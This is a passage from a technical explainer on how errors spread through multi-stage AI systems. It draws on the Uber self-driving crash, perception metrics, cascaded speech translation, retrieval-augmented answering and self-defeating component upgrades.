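| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet, and tracked her until the crash, but it failed to predict that she would cross its lane. The prediction stage used an object's past positions and a goal assigned according to its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of following that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the object's past positions and started again.

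The pedestrian took about 2.4 seconds to cross the left lane, a brisk walking pace, so a few of her past positions would probably have shown where she was heading. But the software discarded those positions each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software combined the short new history with the assumption that her goal was to follow the lane, and predicted that she would travel along it. A wrong label might not have mattered much if the interface had also kept the record of her movement.

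The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If preventing a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards, it braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the limits, not merely to make it less severe. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme maneuvers.

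The delay accounts for only part of the 39 mph impact speed. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 22 meters away when the delay began. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to perhaps 30–35 mph, because the brakes needed more than a second to reach full strength. The earlier errors mattered more, because the car still had room to stop when they occurred. Within the same limits, it needed about 42 meters to stop from 44 mph. A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 meters away, would have left plenty of room, but by 2.5 seconds it was about 48 meters away and had barely enough.

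### Learned, designed and organizational failures

The unstable labels are the failure most likely to have come from learned components, but the NTSB partly blamed them on the design of Uber's system, which made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers had also chosen to have the system discard an object's past positions when its label changed, suppress braking, and not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable.

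Uber also removed a backup by turning off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

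The remaining backup was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the video from the cameras that faced its operators.

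The NTSB also cited research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Improving the software can therefore make the human backup less reliable, so the formula for independent backups doesn't apply.

Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so it knew about the hazard that its prediction software left out. Heavy Duty Trucking quoted NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". The agency also listed the pedestrian's drug impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

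After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, allow for jaywalking and brake without a delay. It also left Volvo's system on. Uber reported that in its own simulation of the crash, a car with newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The newer software also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation can't show how much the other changes would have helped. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25.

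### What a perception error costs

Uber's planner delayed braking because the perception system sometimes detected objects that weren't there. The delay made these false detections less harmful, but it also made it more dangerous to recognize a real person late. A detector's error rate doesn't capture this trade-off, because the harm from each error depends on how the planner responds to it.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score that takes the planner into account. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be at each quarter-second over about the next four seconds. Its output is a probability for every 30-centimeter square on a grid. They run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, then compare the two sets of probabilities.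 The score, called PKL, is

PKL = Σ D(P ‖ Q)

where P is the planner's distribution given the true objects, Q is its distribution given the detected ones, and the sum runs over the future time steps. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all the squares, and is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose there are only two squares, one the car reaches if it drives on and one if it stops. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on. If a phantom object in front of the car cuts this to 10%, the divergence is 1.76, but if one in a nearby parking lot cuts it to 88%, the divergence is only 0.002. A standard detection score would count the two phantoms about equally.

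Philion and colleagues tested this by deleting five vehicles at a time from recorded scenes. The standard score barely depended on which vehicles were deleted, but PKL was much worse when the missing vehicles were close or moving fast. The researchers also asked people recruited online which of two flawed detections was more dangerous, using 75 scenes where the two scores ranked the pair differently. Of the 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. However, some participants' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and human opinion is only a rough guide to what causes crashes.

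A later analysis, *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), found that PKL and mean average precision, a standard detection score, ranked three detectors in the same order overall. The two metrics disagreed more in some conditions, such as at intersections or in dense traffic. For example, the MEGVII detector had similar precision when the car was standing still (0.49) and when it was moving very slowly (0.51), but the effect on planning, as measured by PKL, was about ten times larger when the car was moving (1.35, compared with 0.13).

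PKL measures how much the plan changes, whether or not the change is dangerous. Placing a car two meters too close may cause unnecessary braking, while placing it two meters too far away may cause a collision. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore proposes a precision score that rejects a detection if it puts the object's nearest surface too far beyond that surface's true position.

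Kaul and colleagues, some of whom work at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, estimate how serious perception errors are without running a planner. For a phantom, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake in each frame to avoid it, then multiply the average by the time the phantom lasts to get the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. For a missed object, they use the hardest braking needed at any moment. The table gives their results for cars in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives.

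| System | Phantoms | Total speed lost (m/s) | Missed cars | Sum of peak braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but its phantoms made the car lose about 50% more speed in total. One stayed roughly 20 meters ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The resulting braking was never more than moderate, but it added up to a loss of 26 km/h. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but missed the most cars, so the best choice depends on how the planner handles each kind of error.

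Kaul and colleagues rated 65–93% of errors across two datasets as non-critical. Their method still overstates the danger because it ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical in nuScenes were outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 meters to the side.

### Errors that fade with time

A car receives new sensor data many times a second, so a single bad frame may do little harm. The model that Pan and colleagues use to separate primary from propagated errors includes this effect. At time t, the rate of errors in a downstream component is

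λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α × e^(−β(t − tⱼ))

where λ₀ is the constant rate of the component's own errors, and the sum covers every earlier upstream error, at times tⱼ. The two parameters describe how errors spread:

- α is the immediate rise in the downstream error rate after an upstream error. If α is zero, errors don't spread.
- β is the speed at which that rise fades.

Suppose α is 0.5 errors per second and β is 2 per second. An upstream error raises the downstream rate by 0.5 at first, but by only 0.07 one second later. In total, it causes an average of α/β, or 0.25, additional errors. (For their numerical test, described earlier, Pan and colleagues wrote the initial rise as α × β, so that α itself was the average number of additional errors.)

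Their driving data came from the simulated car mentioned earlier, which had one detector for camera images and one for lidar. The next stage combined the detections to locate objects on the road. Errors were injected at rates meant to imitate bad weather, for example 40% for the camera detector and 25% for the lidar detector in snow. In some scenarios the bad weather lasted for the whole 200 seconds, and in others it came and went. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of location errors in the last 20.

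The predictions of Pan and colleagues' model were about as accurate as those of three standard reliability models when the weather was constant, and significantly more accurate when it was intermittent. This makes sense, since an average rate is a good forecast as long as conditions stay the same. But the standard models used only the times of the downstream errors, while their model also used the upstream ones. The comparison therefore supports the claim that upstream errors help predict downstream ones more strongly than the claim that their effect fades exponentially. The study didn't cover planning, so it didn't measure how the errors affected driving.

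The product rule assumes that an upstream error makes the result wrong for one input and has no effect on the next. In the decay model, an upstream error makes further errors more likely for a while, without making any particular one certain. The decay model therefore gives the expected number of errors over a period instead of the share of inputs with correct results.

Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them, independently. The chance that it gets every frame right for two seconds is only 12%, so a car that needed every frame to be correct would hardly be able to drive. But a tracker can usually bridge gaps of fewer than five frames, and the chance that the detector misses five particular frames in a row is 1 in 100,000.

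Perception systems often miss an object for much longer than they would if errors in each frame were independent, because whatever made the object hard to detect in one frame is usually still there in the next. New data then repeats the error instead of correcting it. In one of Kaul and colleagues' examples, BEVFusion placed no detection within two meters of a real car in its own lane for about 16 seconds.

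In Tempe, no wrong label lasted longer than about 1.2 seconds, but one wrong label followed another as the car approached the pedestrian. A correct prediction in the last second could not restore the lost braking distance. The decay model can describe how quickly a bad label stops causing new prediction errors, but not how much braking distance the car loses in the meantime.

### Joint training

Joint training could reduce the information lost between components. In an *end-to-end* driving system, developers train everything from sensors to plan on the driving task. The components can pass each other long lists of numbers instead of a single label, and training can penalize a perception error according to its effect on the plan. A planner trained this way could learn that an object is still moving even when its label keeps changing. But it could learn to expect jaywalkers at night only if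 its training data included them, so Uber's omission could recur as a gap in the data.

The evidence about which design drives better is mixed, and some of it is old. Philion and colleagues cited a 2019 study by Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, which found that systems with an explicit perception stage outperformed those that worked directly from raw images. That study predates current end-to-end models, so it provides little evidence about them.

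Newer models often combine the modular and end-to-end approaches. *DriveMamba* (2026) describes an end-to-end model that still produces detections, a map and predicted paths for surrounding objects, each with its own score. The prediction scores cover only objects that the model detected to within one meter, so a missed pedestrian lowers the detection score but leaves the prediction scores unchanged. The planning scores measure the distance between the planned path and the recorded one, and how often the planned path would hit something.

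When either design is tested on a recorded drive, the recording continues in the same way whatever the system plans. A small steering error therefore can't put the car in a worse position, and the system gets no chance to correct it. A fair comparison of the two designs would need tests in which the car's actions change what its sensors detect next.

A system with no intermediate outputs would also be much harder to investigate. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software had logged every label and predicted path. If the car had used a network that produced only steering and braking commands, investigators could have learned from the logs that it failed to brake, but not that it had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber could have retrained such a network on more examples of jaywalkers, but would have had no specific rule to correct.

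Adding intermediate outputs to an end-to-end model solves only part of this problem. The planner in a modular system uses only the boxes and paths it receives, but a jointly trained planner may rely on other internal signals. The model could therefore output a correct box around a pedestrian and still plan a path through the pedestrian.

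## Errors passed along in speech translation and document retrieval

The components of speech translation and document retrieval systems exchange text, whereas those of a self-driving car exchange bounding boxes and predicted paths. Text is convenient because people can inspect it and any language model can take it as input, but plain text doesn't show which words were uncertain.

The traditional speech translator is a *cascade*, a pipeline in which a speech recognizer transcribes the audio and a second model translates the transcript. A *direct* model translates audio into text without transcribing it first.

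### One misheard word

Suppose a cascade has to translate the spoken sentence "It was a gray day, and it rained until evening" into German. "Gray day" and "great day" sound similar. The recognizer gives "great" a probability of 40%, "gray" 30% and the British spelling "grey" 30%. It passes on the most probable transcript, and the translation model writes *ein großartiger Tag*, a great day. The German is fluent and matches the transcript, so nothing after the recognizer looks wrong.

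The recognizer gave the right meaning 60% and the wrong one 40%, but the 60% was divided between two spellings. The rain is further evidence for "gray", but it gives a translation model that receives only "great day" little basis for changing the word, since some people enjoy rain and a translator shouldn't correct the speaker. If the model also received the alternatives, it could use the rain to choose between them. If "gray" is four times as likely as "great" before a remark about rain, and the recognizer hasn't already taken this into account, the weights become 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for "gray" and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "great", which makes "gray" 86% likely.

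*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes a real error in spoken question answering. In a question about a subway, the speech recognizer transcribed "mountie" as "Amante". This removed the clue pointing to Canada, and the system answered New York City instead of Toronto. A better language model would hardly have helped, because "Amante" gives no hint of the original word.

### Passing on more than the best guess

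The simplest remedy is a ranked list. The recognizer passes on its n most probable transcripts with their probabilities, the second model translates each one, and the system adds up the probabilities of identical translations. Three transcripts are enough for the gray day example, but longer passages can need far more. Ten doubtful words with two readings each can combine into 1,024 transcripts, and a list of ten covers very few of them.

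A *lattice* stores possible transcripts compactly as a graph. Each link carries a word and its probability, and each path from start to end is a possible transcript. "Great", "gray" and "grey" become three links between the same two points. Ten doubtful words with two options each need only 20 links, plus the links for the words that aren't in doubt. But the next component has to accept a graph, and ordinary translation models take a single string of words.

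Sampling avoids this problem. The system repeatedly draws a complete transcript at random, according to the recognizer's probabilities, and translates it as usual. In ten draws, a reading with a 30% chance appears at least once 97% of the time. One with a 5% chance appears only 40% of the time, so rare readings need many more draws.

In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (2006), Finkel, Manning and Ng studied pipelines that annotate text in stages, for example by working out a sentence's grammar and then marking who did what to whom. They treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, in which each stage's output is a variable that depends on earlier outputs. In each round, they sampled one whole annotation from the first stage, passed it to the second, sampled again, and so on through the last stage. The final output was the one with the most support across rounds. Sampling whole annotations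 keeps their parts consistent, whereas choosing the most probable label for each word separately could produce a combination that no grammatical analysis allows. Sampling beat the usual pipeline, which passes on only each stage's best output, on both tasks tested: marking semantic roles and judging whether one text follows from another.

Sampling does not fix a recognizer that assigns the wrong meaning a higher probability. If "great" had a 55% chance and "gray" 45%, a plain vote over many samples would still produce "great". Sampling helps when several intermediate results lead to the same final answer, as the two spellings do, or when a later stage can identify which samples make sense. It also multiplies the later stages' work by the number of samples.

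Newer systems can pass on the recognizer's uncertainty in a single run. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) describes one such system, LegoSLM. A language model represents each piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. LegoSLM averages these embeddings, weighted by the recognizer's probabilities, so the model would receive a blend of 40% "great", 30% "gray" and 30% "grey". Its developers had to train the language model further to use these blends. Another system, TASU, doesn't pass on the uncertainty but is trained to handle the recognizer's mistakes. Its developers simulate those mistakes in ordinary text and use the result to train an adapter, the part that connects speech to the language model.

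### Cascades and direct models compared

In principle, a direct model has the advantage. Billa defines the *acoustic surplus* of a task as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct output. I(A; Y) measures how much information the audio gives about the correct output, and I(T; Y) does the same for the transcript. The recognizer computes the transcript from the audio, so the surplus can't be negative, and the best possible direct system is at least as good as the best possible cascade. Real systems fall short of the best possible, and by different amounts.

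*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison so far, tested 22 systems on 16 benchmarks and 13 language pairs. Twelve were cascades, four were direct models built mainly for speech, and six were *speech LLMs*, which connect an audio encoder to a general language model and so also translate without a separate transcript. Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the best two speech LLMs, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them on many tests. The older kind of direct model did worse than the cascades and these two speech LLMs.

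Different systems contain different language models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the architecture. Papi and colleagues therefore also compared Qwen3-Omni with cascades that use language models from the same Qwen3 family. The table shows automatic quality scores out of 100, with only the best cascade for each test.

| Test | Qwen3-Omni | Best cascade with Qwen3 | Recognizer in that cascade |
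|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 93.1 | Canary |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | Whisper |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 88.3 | Seamless |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 84.8 | Seamless |
| EuroParl-ST, from English | 91.8 | 91.7 | Canary |
| EuroParl-ST, into English | 87.4 | 87.9 | Canary |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | Whisper |

Qwen3-Omni leads on five of the seven tests, but every gap is below two points, the difference at which human judges agree with the score's ranking about 90% of the time. The comparison also favors the cascades, because the recognizer was chosen after the results were known. A developer has to choose one beforehand, and the choice can change the score greatly. The Seamless cascade was the best on CoVoST2 but scored only 35.8 on WMT's noisy video clips. Replacing Seamless with Whisper while keeping the same language model raised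 that score to 65.0.

A strong second stage can also make up for a weak speech model. OWSM, one of the direct models, scored 51.7 when it translated FLEURS recordings from English by itself. When it only transcribed them and a language model called Aya translated the transcripts, the score was 91.8. OWSM evidently recognized most of the words but had trouble translating them. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) tested several speech models the same way, using each one both to translate directly and to transcribe for a text translator called MADLAD. The cascades generally did better.

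Papi and colleagues checked their automatic scores with native speakers, who rated 60 items in each of eight language pairs. A cascade of Canary and Aya averaged 81.7, compared with 80.4 for Voxtral and 78.3 for Seamless used directly. The cascade came first in five pairs. It led Voxtral by nine points from Italian into English but trailed Seamless by nine from English into Spanish. With so few items per pair, the cascade's overall lead of about one point over Voxtral is weak evidence that it translates better.

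### Where each design does better

Cascades did better than most other systems on emotional speech, even though a transcript leaves out the tone of voice. They also handled long recordings well, while two of the speech LLMs lost more than 90% of their score on them. Voxtral did about as well as the cascades on these recordings. It encodes the audio in chunks but joins them before the language model starts translating. Performance on accented speech depended mostly on the speech component in either design, and performance on names depended mostly on the language model.

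Speech LLMs were more reliable in noise. With several people talking in the background, every system's score fell by at least 38%. Papi and colleagues looked at the outputs and found that the recognizers often produced text that nobody had said. The language model, which had no access to the audio, then repeated these errors or made them worse.

Billa found the opposite. With background talk as loud as the speaker, a cascade built on Whisper lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the three tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from two points ahead of the cascade on one test to 5.6 points behind. The tasks may explain the disagreement. Billa's systems had to pick a news topic, a sentiment or a multiple-choice answer, which is often possible with several words wrong, whereas a translation needs nearly every word. In quiet conditions,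 replacing Whisper with a much smaller version barely changed the cascade's answers.

The overall ranking of cascades and direct systems has shifted only partly. *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (2025) reports that every entry in the 2024 offline track at IWSLT, a conference that runs annual translation contests, was a cascade. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes another cascade, chosen partly because cascades did best again in 2025. In August 2026, *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) still found cascades ahead of the other open models on speech with hesitations and repetitions, though commercial systems scored highest. Gemini, working from audio, beat the open direct models and speech LLMs by a large margin in most languages.

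Direct systems outperformed cascades in other 2026 tests. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which covers Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Naijá (Nigerian Pidgin), both Gemini 3.1 and a direct model with further training on these languages beat a cascade. In *Ti-Audio* (2026), a speech LLM specialized for Tibetan outperformed both cascades and Gemini 3 Flash working from audio. Gemini did better than the specialized model when given written Tibetan, so Gemini's weakness was probably in recognizing the speech. A cascade is a poor choice for a language that has no good speech recognizer.

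Systems that also speak the translation have a third stage, where more errors can arise. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) tested a chain of three separate models for recognition, translation and speech synthesis. On one set of recordings, the chain's translated text scored 0.646, against 0.838 for Qwen3-Omni. But when the researchers scored a transcript of the spoken output, a two-stage system scored highest. It used Voxtral to translate speech directly into text and a separate model to read the text aloud. This system is a cascade, but the term is a little misleading because the first stage is itself a speech LLM.

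### Why direct training doesn't always win

The main reason is that direct models have less suitable training data. They learn best from recordings paired with translations, which are much scarcer than the transcribed recordings used to train a recognizer or the translated documents used to train a translation model. *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) separated the effect of data from that of the model by training the same kind of speech LLM either to translate directly or to write a transcript first and then translate it. At first, writing the transcript first worked better in every language. But the direct version kept improving as researchers added more machine-made translations to the training recordings, and when translating from Catalan it nearly matched the other version's best result.

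DirectSpeech2LLM also shows how much training on one of the separate tasks can help speech translation. Its developers trained it only to recognize speech, yet it translates almost as well as the cascade they treat as the upper limit. Increasing the training audio from 1,000 to 2,800 hours improved its translations further, although none of that audio came with translations.

Some direct models also behave much like cascades. Billa compared Ultravox, a speech LLM, with a cascade of Whisper and the same language model that Ultravox contains. When both chose the wrong topic for a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong topics would give 33%. In 81% of these shared errors the transcript was correct, so the language model was at fault and better speech recognition wouldn't have helped. Billa also found the words of the transcript inside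 the speech LLM's intermediate layers, and removing that information destroyed the speech LLM's performance.

A speech language model has no separate interface between recognizing words and using them, but it can still do the first before the second, and so make the same error at the same step as a cascade. Ultravox and the cascade both turned "Mountie" into "Amante". Not every model works this way. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matching cascade much less often, though it wasn't more accurate.

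### Retrieval followed by generation

A retrieval system can recover from a first-stage failure in a way that a speech translator usually can't, as when the shop chatbot guessed the refund period. The overall accuracy of such a system is

P(found) × P(correct given found) + P(not found) × P(correct given not found)

If the retriever finds the right passage 80% of the time, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time with the passage and 30% without it, the system is correct 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. The product rule would give only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

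The 30% depends on what the model does when the passage is missing. It may answer from memory, abstain (say that it can't answer), or rely on a passage about something similar and be wrong more often than with no text. For this last case, the table uses an assumed 5% instead of 30%.

| When the passage is missing | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers from memory | 78% | 22% | 0% | 78% |
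| The model abstains | 72% | 8% | 20% | 90% |
| Other text misleads the model | 73% | 27% | 0% | 73% |

A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the misled system slightly above the one that abstains, even though the misled system gives more than three times as many wrong answers. For a pharmacy or a law firm, the system in the second row is clearly the best of the three.

The last term also determines how much a better retriever improves accuracy. Raising P(found) from 80% to 90% adds 6 points if the model can answer from memory, 8.5 if the wrong passages mislead it, and 9 if it abstains. Like other backups, memory may fail on the same questions as the retriever, since obscure facts are hard to find and also rare in training data. An engineer should therefore measure the 30% figure on questions where retrieval actually failed, with the wrong passages left in the prompt.

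### Separating retrieval failures from generation failures

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called a retrieved text *sufficient* if a reader could get a plausible answer to the question from it. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. A language model applying this test agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The researchers then classified responses to about 1,450 questions from three benchmarks as correct, wrong or abstentions.

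On Musique, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, the retrieved text was insufficient for 55.4% of questions. The leading models of the time still correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to knowledge from training. Some questions had only two possible answers, and sometimes the text supplied the one fact in a chain that the model didn't already know. When the text was sufficient, models still often made mistakes that better retrieval alone would not have fixed, usually by giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

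Adding documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is welcome, since the documents often contained the answer. But when the documents didn't contain enough information, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. These models date from 2024, so current ones may have quite different rates.

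Making the system abstain whenever the text is insufficient would also discard the 35–62% of answers that were right. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in its answer, and let the system answer only when the combined score was high enough. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10 points for several models. The method did not help the small model Gemma on Musique, where Gemma was right so rarely that its confidence score alone caught most of the errors.

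Irrelevant text seems to do less harm than text that is nearly relevant. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) gave models passages that didn't answer the question. Models abstained 30% less often when the passage mentioned the correct answer in another context than when it was random. In a typical case from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a user asked how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model answered anyway.

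*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) varied the retrieved text while keeping the questions the same. Small models received 1,000 questions with five passages each and instructions to answer or abstain. In one condition, the researchers replaced two of the five passages with near misses that didn't contain the answer. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. In another condition, they replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible false one and surrounded that passage with four near misses. The models should then have abstained, but instructions to do so failed.

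This failure is unsurprising, because a single passage with a clear but wrong answer looks just like a successful search result, and the model can detect the error only if it has already learned the correct answer. Joren and colleagues' test wouldn't detect it either, because it counts a text with a false but plausible answer as sufficient. In the formula, "found" has to mean that the passage is correct as well as relevant.

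### When one answer needs many documents

The formula treats the passage as either found or missing, but some questions need facts from many documents, so the product rule applies within the retrieval step. If a question requires four facts and the retriever finds each one 80% of the time, independently, it finds all four only 41% of the time. With eleven facts, that falls to 9%.

In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers. Each question came with a set of long documents, all relevant, and the sets averaged about eleven documents across the benchmark. Every system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the final answer, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

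| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| All the documents | 68.0 |
| Reports from a separate search of each document | 58.1 |
| Passages from one ordinary search | 33.0 |
| Passages from repeated searches that the model chose | 32.8 |

Ordinary retrieval scored 35 points lower than reading everything. The other 32 points were lost even with every document in the prompt, so that loss comes from generation, including the difficulty of working with such a long text. Repeated searching used about three times as many tokens (pieces of text) as a single search and did not improve the score. On questions that needed only one fact, all the retrieval systems did reasonably well, scoring between 69 and 74, compared with 86.6 with all the documents. The separate searches helped most on questions that required sorting evidence from many documents, probably because they ensured that every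 document was read.

### Merging retrieval and generation

The first system to bear the name RAG, by Lewis and colleagues (2020), was more closely integrated than most of its successors. It gave each retrieved passage z a probability and calculated the probability of an answer y to a question x as

Σ P(z given x) × P(y given x and z)

where the sum runs over the top passages. If one passage with a weight of 0.4 says that refunds end after 14 days, and two with weights of 0.3 each say 30 days, the answer "30 days" wins by 0.6 to 0.4, just as "gray" and "grey" together beat "great". Lewis and colleagues also trained the search query and the answer together, so a passage that led to right answers became easier to find. The typical system today puts all the passages into one prompt without their probabilities. The model can compare them, which the sum can't do, but it has no record of how well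 each one matched.

OneGen removes the separate retriever by using a single model for both searching and writing. Akay and colleagues removed it by putting every document into the prompt, which leaves the model to pick out the relevant lines. This gave the best answers in their test, with a score of 68.0, but searching each document separately cost 38% as much, and a large company's files won't fit into any prompt.

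The evidence from speech suggests that a merged model will do better where suitable training data is plentiful and the separate retriever is weak. The merged model still needs to detect when its documents don't contain the answer, because joint training can't supply a missing passage.

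## Why improving one component can worsen the system, and how faults are traced

A better component can make a system worse, although a better retriever usually improves a RAG system's answers. AlphaGo played worse with a more accurate policy network because that network was too slow. Even when speed doesn't matter, a better component can hurt the system because the components that use its output may have adapted to the old version's errors.

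### Adapting to another component's errors

Suppose the text reader in the invoice pipeline drops the decimal point on 100 of 1,000 invoices, reading $45.00 as 4500, for example, and gets the rest right. Every invoice shows the cents, so an amount without a decimal point is always a mistake, and the payment component has learned to divide such amounts by 100. The reader is only 90% accurate, but the system pays every invoice correctly.

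The company then buys a new reader, which misreads a digit on 20 invoices and makes no other mistakes. It leaves out the cents in whole-dollar amounts, so $45.00 becomes 45. This reading is correct, but the payment component still divides it by 100 and pays 45 cents. If 150 of the correctly read invoices are for whole-dollar amounts, the system now pays the wrong amount on 170 invoices.

| | Reader's accuracy | System's accuracy |
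|---|---|---|
| Old reader | 90% | 100% |
| New reader, same payment component | 98% | 83% |
| New reader, retrained payment component | 98% | 98% |

Retraining the payment component on the new reader's output removes the 150 errors but not the other 20, because a wrong digit looks like any other digit. The system ends up slightly worse than at the start, even though the new reader makes only a fifth as many mistakes, because the old reader's mistakes were easy to correct.

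In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) gave an early account of the problem, which they called *entanglement* and summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a model's input signal is miscalibrated and the model was probably fitted to the miscalibration, so a team that quietly corrects the signal will disrupt the model. The team may not know the model exists, because other groups in a company often start using an output without telling its owners.

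Sculley and colleagues also described *correction cascades*. Suppose a sales forecast runs 20 units too low in one region. Retraining the forecasting model would take time, so a team adds a second model that learns to add 20. If someone later fixes the original model, the final forecast will be 20 units too high. Teams can add further corrections on top of the second model, until improving any single component makes the system worse. They suggested building the correction into the original model, or keeping a frozen copy of an input signal until someone has tested the new version, though a frozen copy can go out of date.

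Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a milder case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets still in the harness became useless, though nothing broke.

### Improvements that backfire after retraining

Retraining everything downstream might seem to solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that it sometimes doesn't. They defined a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that makes one model better on its own test but makes at least one downstream model worse, even after retraining. To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

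- *Upstream error* is what even the best possible downstream model would get wrong with the inputs it receives. It rises if the upstream model improves on things the downstream task doesn't need and gets worse on things it does.
- *Approximation error* arises when the downstream model is too simple to use its inputs fully.
- *Estimation error* arises when the downstream model has too little training data to learn the best way of using them.

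Their main experiment used a system that a self-driving car might contain. It estimates an object's distance by measuring *disparity*, the shift in the object's position between images from two cameras. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity, so a given error in disparity causes about four times as large an error in distance at 40 meters as at 20. Training minimized distance errors for the old model and disparity errors for the new one. The average disparity error on the test fell from 1.28 with the old model to 1.21 with the new one.

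Wu and colleagues then retrained two kinds of detector on each model's output. The table gives average precision, for which higher is better.

| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
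| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, nearby training examples only | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, nearby training examples only | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

Car detection fell by about one point with both detectors. The new model was more accurate within 20 meters, where its disparity error was 1.21 instead of 1.32, but beyond that the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. Most cars were far away, where disparity errors matter most, so the drop in detection probably came from a rise in upstream error.

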